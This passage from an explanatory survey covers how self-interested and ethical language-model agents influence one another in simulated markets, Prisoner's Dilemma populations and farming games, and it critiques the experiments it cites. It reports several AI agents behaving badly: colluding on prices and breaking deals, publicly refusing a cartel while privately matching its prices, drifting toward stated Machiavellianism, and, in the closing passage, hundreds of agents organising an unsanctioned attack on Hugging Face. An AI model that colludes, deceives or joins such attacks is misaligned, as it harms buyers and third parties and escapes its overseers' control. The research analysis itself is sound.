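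In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed under human pseudonyms in a vending simulation. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Breaking its word gave its customers cheaper goods. Vending Times also reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechFeed attributes that figure to the version without competitors, and ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first in the competitive version, the Arena, with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000.

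An ethical seller can steer its rivals in such a market by charging $2 whatever happens. The other seller in the example then earns $5 by matching that price and nothing by charging $3, so matching is its best reply even if there is only one round and it remains self-interested. The ethical seller gives up the $3 in extra profit it would have made in a cartel. It also needs enough stock. If it had only five drinks, the rival could charge $3 to the customers the ethical seller couldn't serve, about four of whom would pay, and earn $8.

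To test this, researchers could run the same market with and without a seller that refuses to collude and compare the prices the other sellers charge. Looking only at the sellers' messages would be misleading. NeuronFeed describes a case in which Fable 5 publicly refused to join a cartel but privately planned to match the others' prices, which could cost buyers as much as an open agreement.

### Rivalry between groups

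Competition might also make agents more cooperative with their own side. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* tested this with six agents, all copies of one model, playing repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the first condition, there were no teams and everyone played everyone. In the second, the agents were split into two teams of three and played only against the other team. In the third, they had the same team split but played everyone, including teammates. Each condition ran five times per model, and the table gives the average cooperation rate.

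| Model | No teams | Rival team only | Teams, everyone plays everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the third condition, mainly with their own teammates. Cogito didn't follow this pattern and answered questions about the game less accurately. The paper concludes that pressure from a rival group encourages cooperation within a group, as one theory proposes for humans.

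A simpler explanation may be that the prompts also changed the agents' goal. Agents without teams were told to get the highest personal score, those in the second condition the highest group score, and those in the third both. Cooperating with a teammate always raises the pair's combined score, so an agent that wants its group to score well should cooperate with its teammates even if no other group exists. The second condition couldn't reveal this because teammates never met.

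A rough calculation fits this explanation, since neither model had to cooperate more with rivals to reach its average in the third condition. In that condition, 6 of the 15 matches were between teammates. If all matches were equally long and agents treated the other team exactly as in the second condition, Phi-4 would have needed to cooperate with teammates about 88% of the time to average 43%, and Qwen3 about 45% of the time to average 32%.

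Qwen3 and Phi-4 also cooperated more in the first round of a match, when they didn't know who their partner was. Their rates were 39% and 43% in the third condition, compared with 26% to 29% in the others. The group goal could explain this too. Two of an agent's five possible partners were teammates. If partners cooperate at rate q, cooperating with an unknown partner changes the group's expected points in that round by

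(2/5)(3 − 2q) − (3/5)(1 + q) = 0.6 − 1.4q,

which is positive as long as q is below 43%. An agent that cared more about beating the other team than about its own team's total would still defect.

To isolate the effect of rivalry, researchers could remove the contest between the teams but keep the teams, the matches and the goal of a high group score. If teammates cooperated just as often, their shared goal would be the cause. An ethical agent could then try to encourage cooperation without a rival team, by persuading its targets to count one another's points as their own.

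## When self-interested agents change ethical ones

Self-interested agents can also influence ethical ones. They may exploit ethical agents until none are left in the population, even though no individual agent has changed. An ethical agent may also learn from experience to defect while still caring about the others as much as before. If it runs on a language model, the values it states may drift during a conversation.

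### Selection against ethical agents

Suppose a population plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in random pairs. At first 90% of the agents always cooperate and the rest always defect. If a share x cooperates, a cooperator averages 3x points and a defector 1 + 4x. Each type leaves copies in proportion to its payoff, so the next generation's share of cooperators is

x × 3x / [x × 3x + (1 − x)(1 + 4x)].

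| Generation | Share that cooperates | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |

Defectors take over in eight generations, although the average agent ends up with about a third of what it had at the start. Selection favours agents that do better than their neighbours, even if they make the whole population poorer.

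Cooperators can outcompete defectors if they reciprocate. When they play tit-for-tat in ten-round games, they average 9 + 21x points and defectors average 10 + 4x, where x is the share of tit-for-tat players in the population. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads once x exceeds 1/17. But after the defectors have gone, agents that always cooperate earn as much as tit-for-tat players, so they can become common by chance, and defectors can then return.

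Agents can spread because users copy one another, without anyone deliberately breeding them. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models users who copy more successful users' choice of model and instructions. An agent's behaviour in tests may also be a poor guide to whether it would spread. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), unconditional defectors spread through simulated populations as the stakes grew, but the language models tested generally cooperated more as payoffs rose to ordinary sizes.

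An ethical agent can lose out even if nobody exploits it. In the farming game in *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026), agents grow hops or barley, trade to brew beer, and decide how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in new farms. An agent that sends half its beer to humans can invest only half as much as one that keeps everything. If farms lasted only one round, the ratio of sharers to keepers would halve every round, and a population with 99 sharers for every keeper would be evenly split after about seven rounds.

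Sharers can defend themselves by refusing to trade with keepers. If sharers are a fraction x of the population, a sharer finds a willing partner with probability x and invests half its beer, or x/2 on average. A keeper can trade only with other keepers, so it invests 1 − x on average. Sharers therefore become more common only when x is above 2/3. Below that level, refusing to trade with keepers speeds up their decline.

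Agents that share but trade with anyone weaken this defence, because they give away no more than the enforcers and never lose a trade. Chassang proves that a rule against trading with such agents doesn't help, and neither does any finite chain of further rules, each against trading with agents who lack the previous one, because an agent can drop the last rule and do just as well. A rule against trading with anyone who lacks that same rule does stop rare mutants from spreading. It can still fail in a finite population, where repeated mutations may push the enforcers below the level they need.

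A simulation with 100 farms run by the language model GPT-6 Luna tested three written constitutions, each in ten runs of 100 rounds.

| Starting rules | Beer produced | Share sent to humans | Beer sent to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send at least half to humans | 17,016 | 13.9% | 2,371 |
| Also refuse partners that don't share | 15,787 | 21.6% | 3,412 |
| Also refuse partners without such rules | 13,034 | 26.7% | 3,472 |

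Enforcement slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the last 20 rounds, farms sent only about 6% to humans under all three constitutions. Humans got hardly more beer under the strictest rules than under the middle set because refused trades reduced production. Sharing stayed higher for longer under a fourth constitution, whose followers shared and refused trades only while they were a large enough majority. Its drawback is that followers stop sharing when they are outnumbered.

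Besides selection, the model's own revisions also changed the constitutions on these farms. It revised each one after every round in light of recent results, and may have diluted the sharing rule even where selection wasn't working against sharers. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, separated the effects of selection and rewriting by adding a condition in which agents were replaced at random. Their 20 agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems, and rewritten copies of successful agents' prompts replaced the agents that went bankrupt. When agents had to pay for the text they produced, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% in 25 rounds. Under random replacement it rose to 67%, so the rewriting didn't cause the fall.

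The agents in that market had no ethical aims and never learned how they were paid. Accuracy disappeared because it took more text, and concern for others could disappear in the same way if it made an agent slower or more expensive.

Selection sometimes works against selfish agents. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the better-scoring half of each generation survived and advised the next. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o. In *Why Are We Moral?*, selfish agents did badly partly because they attacked each other as rivals, so each faced groups of moral agents alone.

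### Learning to defect

An ethical agent can start defecting without any change in its objective if it comes to expect less cooperation from its partner. In a Stag Hunt with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, a prosocial agent that counts its partner's points half as much as its own (λ = 1 in Apt and Schäfer's objective) hunts as long as it puts the chance of its partner hunting at 1/3 or more. Suppose it estimates that chance from its record, in which partners have hunted in three of five rounds. If it then plays five rounds with a partner that never hunts, its estimate drops to 3/10 and it stops hunting.

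Something similar may have happened to Claude Opus 5.5 in Guo and colleagues' orchard, where it stopped sparing apples when the other models kept eating them. GPT-4o also cooperated less after playing with o1.

Hsing and colleagues found a related pattern in Sugarscape, the trading simulation, among neutral agents with no trained altruists present. Agents that completed five trades or fewer lowered their self-rated cooperation by 1.00 and raised their self-interest by 1.32. Those with more than 20 trades raised their cooperation by 0.75, and their self-interest didn't change. Hsing and colleagues conclude that early refusals made agents lastingly pessimistic, but agents that turned selfish for some other reason would also have traded less. It is also puzzling that the reported average for cooperation fell from 3.0 to 2.38, since the changes average almost exactly zero across all 100 agents.

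Withdrawing cooperation can also be sensible. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected and never gossiped, the others gave it less and less as reports of its behaviour spread. This limits exploitation and does no harm if the agents still help those who cooperate. A test should measure how the ethical agent treats cooperators before and after it has met defectors. Measuring only the group's results isn't enough, because one antisocial agent can change them directly, as one did in a five-agent fishery in *Social Priors* (2026).

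### Misalignment contagion

Talk can lower cooperation as well as raise it. Hsing and colleagues showed this with an agent trained to argue for defection. Chang and colleagues studied whether talk also changes the values a model professes. They use "misalignment contagion" to mean the spread of bad behaviour from one language model to another through interaction, without retraining.

The experiments covered more than 3,500 games with four models. In each game, three players played five rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or the Stag Hunt. Each round, every player sent a message of under 25 words and then chose separately whether to cooperate with each of the other two. In some groups, all three players had the default prompt, which describes a competitive game player. In the mixed groups, one player had the default prompt, one had a benevolent prompt that adds concern for others, and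 one had a malicious prompt with instructions to win by any means, including lying.

Before and after each game, the default player answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits, such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). Its score for a trait is the share of answers that fit the trait, from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each score changed over the game. The last two columns are for mixed groups in which the researchers added reminders at every turn to try to prevent the drift.

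| Model and trait | All default | Mixed | Mixed, prompt repeated | Mixed, prompt repeated and traits restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, agreeableness | −0.17 | −0.32 | −0.46 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Machiavellianism | +0.06 | +0.36 | +0.45 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, agreeableness | −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Machiavellianism | +0.14 | +0.25 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, agreeableness | +0.04 | +0.03 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
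| Qwen2.5-72B, Machiavellianism | −0.09 | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b, agreeableness | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Machiavellianism | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Only the difference between the first two columns can be contagion from the other prompts. Llama's agreeableness fell by 0.32 in the mixed group, but it also fell by 0.17 among default players, so the mixed group accounts for the remaining 0.15. More than half of DeepSeek's rise in Machiavellianism also occurred without a malicious player. Qwen reacted almost identically in both kinds of group. gpt-oss-120b's scores on these traits hardly changed, though its stated willingness to cooperate with copies of itself rose by 0.07 among default players and 0.10 in mixed groups. Clear contagion therefore appeared in two of the four models.

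Even in those two, the source of the effect is uncertain because the benevolent and malicious players always appeared together. If the benevolent player restrained the default player, a malicious player alone would have done more damage than the table shows. Testing two default players with either one malicious player or one benevolent player would separate the two effects.

The default player is also an imperfect stand-in for an ethical agent. Its answers before the game resembled the benevolent player's, but its prompt described it as competitive. The scores measure what it said about itself rather than how often it cooperated, and the two can differ. Hsing and colleagues' trained agents honoured most of their trades while describing themselves as selfish.

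### Repeating the prompt or restating the traits

Models attend less to their opening prompt as a conversation grows, and Chang and colleagues suggest that this contributes to the drift. Repeating the prompt often made the drift worse, although it should have helped if fading attention were a cause. This is probably because the default prompt contains nothing about kindness or honesty. The model's agreeableness came from its training, and each repetition reinforced only its role as a competitive player. Fading attention also can't easily explain the original drift, since a model less influenced by this prompt should have become less competitive.

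Their alternative, steering with implicit traits, states the missing values in the prompt. Before the game, the researchers identify every trait on which the model scores above 0.85. During the game, they repeat the prompt and add that the model adheres to a statement expressing one or more of those traits, such as that people deserve kindness and respect. This method doesn't require access to the model's weights. By the researchers' count, it did better than repeating the prompt alone in 33 of 40 comparisons.

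Llama's agreeableness fell by only 0.06 when the reminder appeared at every turn. When each turn had a one-in-four chance of including the reminder, agreeableness fell by 0.35, which is no better than with no reminders.

The test also favours the method, because the added statements come from the same collection as the questions. A model prompted with a statement that it believes in kindness will probably agree that kindness matters, whether or not it plays more kindly. Counting its cooperative moves, or using a questionnaire from another source, would be a fairer test.

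Even with restated traits, the malicious player still had the highest win rate for every model, from 44% with DeepSeek to 86% with Llama. If users copied whichever agent won most often, the malicious prompt could spread even if every other agent kept its values.

### Unequal treatment and objections within a group

Ethical agents may also lose their commitment because of how an institution treats them. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents Under Policy-Induced Inequities* that unfair policies made agents less willing to help and that the effect spread to others. In an earlier version, *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (2025), agents rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to do things such as donate, volunteer or recycle. Their ratings fell by 25% to 32% when only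 some agents received recognition for the same good deeds, and by 19% to 23% when some bore a heavier burden.

The researchers then placed 104 GPT-4o agents in a network, with an average of six neighbours each, and gave a fifth of them unequal burdens. Each link was active in a tenth of the rounds, so an agent saw about six of its neighbours' decisions over ten rounds. By then most agents reported more unfairness, and willingness to help kept falling, even among agents that hadn't been given unequal burdens.

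The researchers attribute this to perceived unfairness, because agents that perceived more unfairness were less willing to help. But the agents could see their neighbours' decisions, so they may have copied lower ratings. A follow-up test could add a few agents that give low ratings without having been treated unfairly. If willingness fell just as far, self-interested neighbours could weaken the norm without any unequal policy. As with the trait questionnaires, these ratings are stated intentions, and the agents gave up nothing by helping.

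One agent's refusal to join a group's plan may achieve little. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research, describes a real case from July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents organised an unsanctioned attack on the company Hugging Face. One agent declined to take part on ethical grounds, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on their shared message board joined. An objection to a single step had more effect. An agent that asked the group before taking the step dropped it when another objected, though the attack continued.
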